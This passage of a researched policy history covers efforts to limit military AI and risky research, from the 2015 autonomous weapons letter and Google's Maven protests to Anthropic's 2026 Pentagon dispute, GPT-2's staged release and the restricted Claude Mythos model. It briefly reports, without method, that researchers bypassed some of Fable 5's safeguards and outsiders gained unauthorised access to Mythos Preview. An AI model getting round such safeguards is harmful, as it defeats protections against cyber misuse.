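In September 2009, seven months after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted states to negotiate a ban on armed autonomous machines and limits on remote-controlled ones. The committee had no power over anyone, including other roboticists. But it joined the human rights groups that launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and in 2014 diplomats in Geneva began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

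Mainstream AI researchers joined the calls for restrictions with the open letter of July 2015. According to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came up with the idea. He and Toby Walsh announced the letter at the field's main international conference, in Buenos Aires. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They exempted cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, and the word "offensive" left room for systems that shoot down incoming missiles. They mainly feared that such weapons, being cheap and requiring no rare materials, would soon reach terrorists and warlords once the big armies had started making them. They also wanted to protect their profession, because they worried that military uses might turn the public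 against AI in general.

Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers at the launch, and over 11,000 from others. Stop Killer Robots (2015) recorded a later total of 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers in the field, or about one in seven. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter's purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". The signatories did not promise to refuse any work.

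In August 2017, 116 founders and heads of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons about autonomous weapons. They had more to lose than academics did, since armies might want their companies' products. They welcomed a new group of government experts, regretted that its first meeting had been cancelled because some states had not paid their dues, and implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Their letter does not contain the word "ban", but the Guardian reported that they had called for an outright ban. That was an easy inference, since some of them had asked for one two years before.

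The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal autonomous weapons pledge* of July 2018 again called for international laws, but this time the signatories also bound themselves. Since these laws did not exist, they pledged to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted 2,400 individuals and over 160 companies and organisations as signatories. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed as an individual.

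The pledge is clear about building such a weapon but vague about what counts as supporting one. A company that sells a general-purpose model to an army may never learn what the army does with it. The signatories did not create a body to hear complaints or decide such cases, so each of them has to judge their own conduct. This hardly mattered in 2018, when few AI companies sold anything an army could use to pick targets.

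Six robot makers made a narrower promise in October 2022. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree said they would not arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and would check how customers planned to use them where possible. Their motive was commercial as well as moral, because the sight of armed robots may put off civilian customers. The companies said they did not object to the technology that governments already used for defence and policing. Ghost Robotics, an American company whose four-legged robot was shown with a rifle mounted on it at an army trade show in 2021, did not sign. A maker that refuses to arm its robots may also be unable to stop buyers from doing so. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked very much like Unitree's.

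### Who chose the words "killer robots"

Journalists hardly needed to exaggerate, because the campaigners chose the phrase "killer robots" themselves. Human Rights Watch used it in the subtitle of a 2012 report, and the coalition of 2013 took it as its name. A week after the 2015 letter, Asaro argued for a treaty in an essay that Scientific American published as *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that the 2018 pledge was a way of avoiding "a dystopian future with robots flying around killing everybody", and Common Dreams (2018) used the remark as a display quotation.

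Most of the pictures in the press coverage showed robots. Fox News (2018) illustrated its story on the pledge with the Kuratas, a giant armed robot from Japan. According to the caption, a pilot or someone with a smartphone controls it, so it was not the kind of weapon the signatories had promised not to build. Russell has long complained about pictures of the Terminator. He thinks they make readers imagine conscious machines in the distant future, even though, in his view, engineers could build an effective autonomous weapon with parts that already exist.

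In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute tried to replace that image with *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down politicians and students. They showed it to diplomats in Geneva, and it drew millions of views online. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film frightened people with an implausible story. Scharre said it assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them away from terrorists, and find no defence against them. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied that the technology was feasible and companies were already developing small armed drones. They argued that a treaty was worth having because it would prevent mass production.

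Campaigners got the attention they wanted. As WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* put it, the term "autonomous weapons" doesn't draw the same fear or wonder. It is much less certain that the attention changed anyone's mind. In a 2018 survey experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when first reminded of such films. But the films may not have caused their opposition, since they had chosen for themselves what to watch. In a 2016 study of American opinion, Michael Horowitz found that opposition also depended heavily on circumstances. People became more favourable when he told them that other countries were developing the weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops.

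Scharre criticizes one film, but a broader objection is that the label "killer robots" draws attention to machines that kill with no human involved, and away from software that helps people kill faster. The label does not cover, for example, a program that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve. The campaigners can fairly reply that they were trying to get a treaty, which needs a definable weapon, and that "decision-support software" would never have attracted a large audience. But the first big protest inside an AI company was about this kind of software.

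### A boycott and a staff revolt

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April Walsh and more than fifty other researchers, from about thirty countries, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or collaborate with any part of it until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, said that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". The researchers called off the boycott within a week.

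The boycott succeeded quickly and completely, partly because the demand was so easy to meet. One person could grant it, and by his own account he only had to rule out something KAIST had never planned. The centre stayed open. Its declared subjects included command systems, undersea navigation and software for recognising and tracking objects, and an engineer could use that software in an autonomous weapon as easily as in anything else. The boycotters won a public promise, but no outsider could check whether KAIST kept it.

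Google's employees were asking for much more that spring. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). They objected even though the work would probably not have breached the pledge that AI researchers signed in Stockholm that July, because humans still made the decisions to attack.

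Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google's staff had kept their own employer out of Maven, but the Pentagon did not have to give up the project. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work.

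The rule lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the blog post explaining the change, and cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". In May 2024, while the rule still stood, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that supplying the Israeli military already violated Google's principles, but Google did not end the contracts.

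### Anthropic's two exceptions

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and xAI (Musk's AI company). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Anthropic became the company best known for objecting to military uses of AI, but it was already supplying the military and wanted to continue.

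Anthropic fell out with the government over the terms for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The exceptions mattered because no treaty or American law specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful uses would cover them.

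Anthropic's position was also milder than the 2018 pledge, whose signatories agreed that the decision to take a human life "should never be delegated to a machine". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. By that reasoning, a sufficiently reliable model might be acceptable. He also accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions.

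On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give way. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own deal.

Staff at OpenAI and Google had anticipated this in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to refuse what Anthropic had refused and warned that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear "that the other will give in". The evening before OpenAI signed its deal, the letter had just over 200 signatures, about 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) compared those numbers with workforces of nearly 200,000 at Google's parent company and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI.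 By 10 March, nearly 900 people had signed. More than thirty employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, an unusual step for a competitor's staff, but it did not change the outcome. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

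Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon in late April. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 600 Google employees sent the company a letter the same day, urging it to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not know how the Pentagon was using its models on a classified network. The three companies' positions differed mainly in who could enforce a limit.

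| Company | Uses allowed | Autonomous weapons | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer, which the Pentagon rejected) | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | Excluded by contract | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude |
| OpenAI (February 2026) | All lawful uses | OpenAI said its deal excluded them; some analysts found wide loopholes | OpenAI says it keeps full control |
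| Google (April 2026) | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" for them without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust its filters when the government asks |

The Decoder also reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Google also agreed that it had no right to veto lawful operational decisions. In 2026 Google replaced its 2018 promise about its own conduct, which it could change at will, with a statement of how it hoped a customer would act.

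The fullest account of the opposition inside Google is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned over the deal. He describes emailing three chief executives, who never replied, and gathering about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and Google signed the deal without acting on the proposal. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge, and Turner faults him for staying. Whether Dean broke the pledge depends on what counts as support, which the pledge does not define.

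Turner was just as disappointed in the people who had led the campaign against autonomous weapons. Two days before Anthropic's deadline, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell chairs. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage, and the association promised to poll its members on a statement of support. Neither the poll nor the statement appeared. Yoshua Bengio's office also declined to make a statement. Turner concedes that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. But Russell was cautious even in public, saying it was up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand as Anthropic.

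The staff had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that protesters once used. Google could also point to rivals that had already accepted similar terms. In May, its DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise, which Nolan (2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*) describes as a bid to form the first union at a frontier AI lab. A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and Turner left the same month. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google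 has kept its contract despite the resignations.

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, and Anthropic has won one of the resulting lawsuits and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as writing that the invocation of national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government ..." On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work it had been hired to support. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors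 to use it in their defence work, though other agencies may still buy it (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, a request the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The second ruling could discourage other companies from copying Anthropic, since the judges treated a limit built into a product as grounds for exclusion, whatever the motive. In her ruling for Anthropic, Lin still accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. On 1 May the department named eight companies, including Google, that have agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

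Anthropic could afford to refuse. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to the share-sale prospectus cited in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That share might have been larger without the ban, and the company warns in the prospectus that it could also lose commercial customers over the dispute. Still, Anthropic has kept to its two exceptions for nine months under heavy pressure from its own government, longer than many people would have predicted. This has kept its own model out of some uses, but the Pentagon has models from at least three competitors.

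### Weapons in service

None of these contracts proves that a chatbot is choosing targets on its own. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan said that models such as Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and he was more worried about the precedent for later systems. Most existing autonomous weapons came from arms manufacturers, few of which had signed anything.

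Some autonomous weapons are older than the campaign. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radar stations without an operator choosing which one. In 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, though the panel did not establish whether it had killed anyone that way. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before this November's UN conference, Amnesty International warned of growing reports that armies were already testing and deploying such systems. Activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

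Outsiders usually cannot tell how much control a human had over a particular attack, because the same drone may have both a manual and an autonomous mode. This makes it very hard to say whether researchers have slowed the use of autonomous weapons. Armies may have held back because campaigners stigmatized these weapons, or because the weapons did not work well enough. Nobody has shown which, and the second explanation will matter less as the technology improves.

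### The talks in Geneva

The researchers' oldest demand, a treaty, has come closer to success in the past year than ever before. In March 2026 the number of states in favour of opening negotiations on a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told the United Nations (2026). The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

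The convention's review conference, held every five years, began considering that report on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and decisions need the consent of all 128 parties. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections about procedure. Early on 21 November, after hours of argument over a few words, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying it would be binding.

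The Swiss chair of the meeting called this a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. The ordinary laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so an army may not deliberately attack civilians with one. But eleven years after the 2015 letter, no treaty prohibits building, selling or using them.

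Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare to negotiate outside the UN convention, so that no single government could block a text. The hundred or so countries that favour binding rules could probably agree on a treaty that way, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

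## Have researchers managed to restrict what they study and publish?

Researchers can hold back a paper or a model without asking anyone, whereas a weapons treaty needs governments to agree. AI companies can withhold models, conferences can reject papers, and scientists can refuse to work on a subject. They have tried all three since 2019. These restrictions have often delayed or limited access to the work, but have seldom stopped other people from doing the same work.

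### GPT-2

AI researchers usually publish their code and trained models with their papers, so that others can check the results and build on them. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, Shevlane writes that AI systems therefore leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific results though they may also be hazardous machines. OpenAI, then a non-profit, broke with this custom on 14 February 2019.

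OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and could continue a prompt fluently for a page or more. On popular subjects such as Brexit, it wrote something reasonable about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure it had made the right decision. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

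In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, watch what people did with each one, and share the largest with selected partners in the meantime.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Published samples of text from all four sizes, for research on detection |
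| August | 774 million | Reported on work with four research institutions, which were studying misuse, bias and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a program for detecting its output |

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines about GPT-2, such as the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), not from OpenAI's announcement. It was a tolerable paraphrase of OpenAI's reasons, but it made a tentative experiment sound like a firm conclusion. OpenAI also helped create the excitement. According to The Next Web, it emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they held their stories until a set time, so many reports appeared on the same day. It also let some reporters try the model, which most researchers could not do. The Next Web suggested that an honest headline would have been "OpenAI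 improves machine learning model for text generator", but that would have left out the one really unusual thing, OpenAI's decision to withhold the model.

According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), academic language researchers reacted mostly with hostility, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was hiding it only to generate hype. François Chollet, who created the widely used Keras programming library, also called it a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Sam Bowman of New York University objected more carefully in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), saying he thought the compromise slowed down researchers "without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, added that it would hurt students and academics with few resources while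 doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model. The digital rights group EFF feared that large companies would follow OpenAI's example and publish less, and wanted at least academics to have full access.

OpenAI had defenders too. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, thought it had done the right thing but explained it badly. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media was easier to make than ever, at a time when people relied on social media for the truth more than they ever had. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered how their products might change democratic debate.

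The prediction that others would copy the model was easier to check than the charge of hype, which concerned motives. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them also held back. The company Hugging Face chose not to release a large version, and researchers in Seattle withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a similar system. A student in Munich trained a full-size model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after long discussions with people who disagreed with him. So a voluntary norm held for about six months among people with no obligation to OpenAI. Then, within days of OpenAI's August report, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size version, which they had trained on about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

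When it released the full GPT-2 model in November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already public. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. A detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered that too unreliable to use on its own. We can't tell from this whether the caution was necessary. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, or perhaps the versions available for most of the year were too weak to be worth misusing.

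EFF's fear about secrecy proved well founded, though GPT-2 may have had little to do with the secrecy that followed. OpenAI gave customers access to the next model, GPT-3, through an online service and never published the model itself. In 2023, it also withheld GPT-4's size, training method and data. The GPT-4 report, which Vice quotes, cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, and a company with something to sell would have kept many of the same secrets even without safety concerns.

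### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later Amodei was running Anthropic, which made a similar choice for a much more capable model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. These skills help attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

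Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that the company considered Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, the first such judgement by a major developer since GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* said that the industry had scoffed at the GPT-2 warning in 2019, but that this time there was real evidence of danger, namely thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers.

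In 2026, unlike in 2019, reporters also had the results of an outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model, and Scientific American reported that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any of those tasks before April 2025. But the institute's simulated networks had hardly any of the defences that real ones have. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", and said that many of his colleagues had expected roughly this much progress. He added that security officers and vendors have good reason to stress the worst case. They were also among the main people reporters would naturally call.

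The most useful check on the argument is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch separated two skills that much of the debate had treated as one. For one of them, writing exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

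The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing to search with, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same computing. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but could not say that Mythos was a big jump in everything. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host accused of alarmism over the model, was also undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

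On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public and described its safeguards as "now robust enough". The company had been working on them for months, so the first statement may have been cautious. Still, Anthropic both set the condition for ending the restriction and judged whether it had been met, much as OpenAI had in 2019.

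Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the vetted partners. When separate AI systems detect that a Fable user is asking about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they pass the request to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) opened by noting that Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. A photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) said that the company "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". A reader who saw only the caption might have thought that Anthropic had released the same model it had withheld, when the public version offered most of the model's abilities but kept the dangerous ones restricted.

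The United States then imposed a tighter restriction than Anthropic had chosen. On 12 June it applied export controls to both models after learning that researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even those who worked for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added a further safeguard, and the public regained access the next day. Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement since. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use, while anyone can use the more heavily guarded version, Fable 5.2.

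Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within weeks, despite the restriction. But restricting it accomplished more than restricting GPT-2 had, mainly because people could use the time to find and repair flaws. By June, Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 serious ones, although Anthropic admitted that checking and repairing them was taking longer than finding them. There had been nothing comparable to repair in 2019. Mythos was also far harder to copy. Two graduates with free computing could match GPT-2 in six months, whereas Anthropic expected other AI companies to need six to twelve months to build models like Mythos. It warned that those companies might then release their models without safeguards.

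### Impact statements

Most AI researchers do not work on models like these. They care about getting papers into a few prestigious conferences, which gives those conferences some power over the whole field. In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University proposed using that power by having peer reviewers insist that authors disclose the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits.

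In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors had to consider both good and bad outcomes, but those with purely theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. Reviewers could separately flag a paper as unethical and send it to a panel of specialists. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions. According to its programme chairs, thirteen went to ethics reviewers, and the chairs rejected four on ethical grounds.

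Some of the resulting statements were thoughtful. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 for a 2021 study. Authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and some suggested ways to reduce harm. But the statements varied a great deal in how specific and certain they were. A statement could satisfy the rule without being informative, for example by saying only that a faster algorithm could help or hurt people depending on how they use it.

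In 2022 Carolyn Ashurst and three colleagues published a dataset of the statements from all the NeurIPS 2020 papers, about 1,900 of them. They compared authors' willingness to discuss harms across countries, subjects and kinds of employer. They recommended better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what a good statement contains, which suggests that these had been lacking. Shevlane also found the incentives weak, because an author who wants a paper accepted has reason to avoid controversial topics in the statement. Even a sincere author may have little to go on, because research is far removed from its eventual applications.

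NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist. Under the rules for 2025, authors had to say whether they had discussed positive and negative effects on society, and whether they had safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The organisers rejected unread any paper that lacked the checklist, but authors could answer "no" and give a reason. ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, and supplies a ready-made sentence for authors who think no consequences of their work need highlighting. The main conferences on language processing require a section on a paper's limitations and a checklist on responsible research.

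These rules have some value because they have made it normal for authors to spend a few minutes considering the consequences of their work, but they restrict very little research. Reviewers see a paper after the work is finished, and often after the authors have posted it online, so a rejection denies the authors a publication credit but doesn't stop others from using the method.

### Faces and crime

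In February 2020, during an online discussion of the new NeurIPS rule, Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He had created YOLO, a program that locates and labels objects in an image fast enough to work on live video. He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. In a jokey 2018 paper on YOLO's third version, he had already worried about what armies might do with computer vision, and noted that the US Navy's research office was paying for some of his work.

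Redmon gave up much more than someone who signs a letter, but others continued developing the program without him. Another developer released a fourth version in April 2020, a company released a fifth in June, and the version numbers have since reached double figures. All of Redmon's published code remained available. His decision probably had more effect as an example than as a restriction, since people still cite it when they argue about researchers' responsibilities.

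In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that some of its researchers had written software to predict whether someone was a criminal from a photograph of their face. It claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and said that the publisher Springer Nature would publish the paper. In June a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology replied with an open letter, which more than 2,400 researchers and others eventually signed. They asked for three things:

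- that the publisher withdraw its offer and explain how reviewers had assessed the paper;
- that it condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and admit its part in encouraging such research;
- that all publishers refuse similar studies in future.

They objected to more than inaccuracy. Such a program learns from records of arrests and convictions. If police search one group more than another, its members will appear in the records more often, and a program can reproduce that pattern perfectly while revealing nothing about who is likely to commit a crime. Better engineering would not help, because the label "criminal" is itself the problem. This made the demand unusually precise, since a publisher can recognise a paper that predicts crime from faces much more easily than one that advances AI dangerously.

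Springer Nature answered that it had already rejected the paper. The editor had decided on 16 June, about a week before the letter came out, so the letter cannot have caused the rejection, though earlier outrage may have. The university took down its press release. Soon afterwards, another article that claimed to detect criminal tendencies in faces was retracted from a Springer journal by its authors. The stated reason was that they had not sought approval from an ethics committee.

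The third demand had less success outside its narrow subject. In January 2021 *Scientific Reports*, a journal from the same publishing group, published a study by Michal Kosinski of Stanford. Using photographs of more than a million people, he found that a face recognition program could tell liberals from conservatives 72% of the time when shown one of each. Kosinski presented this as a warning about privacy. Like the work the signatories opposed, the study infers a hidden trait from a face, although they had not asked publishers to refuse papers about politics.

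On 30 June 2020, the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, called on governments and companies to immediately suspend their use of face recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's rights. The committee cited errors that differ by race and gender. It did not call for limits on research into the technology.

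Some companies had announced limits on face recognition earlier that month, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. These limits applied only to the companies that announced them, and were not always strict. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes matching faces. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to police, and in 2025 American immigration officers began using a phone app to identify people by their faces.

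Withdrawing research materials has not fully stopped their use either. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan later examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited this collection or one of two others, and found that researchers had kept using withdrawn photographs, often through copies or new datasets made from the old ones.

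### Artificial consciousness

In *Artificial Suffering*, a 2021 paper, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Nobody knows whether such research can succeed, but Metzinger argues that engineers might unknowingly create a system that suffers, because no accepted theory explains which systems are conscious. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology. Since the machines could not consent and people could not easily undo the harm, he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to take the risk.

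He did not expect the ban to stay so broad. He proposed four conditions, each of which he considers necessary for suffering, and wanted researchers to keep refining them:

- the system is conscious, so that it has experiences at all;
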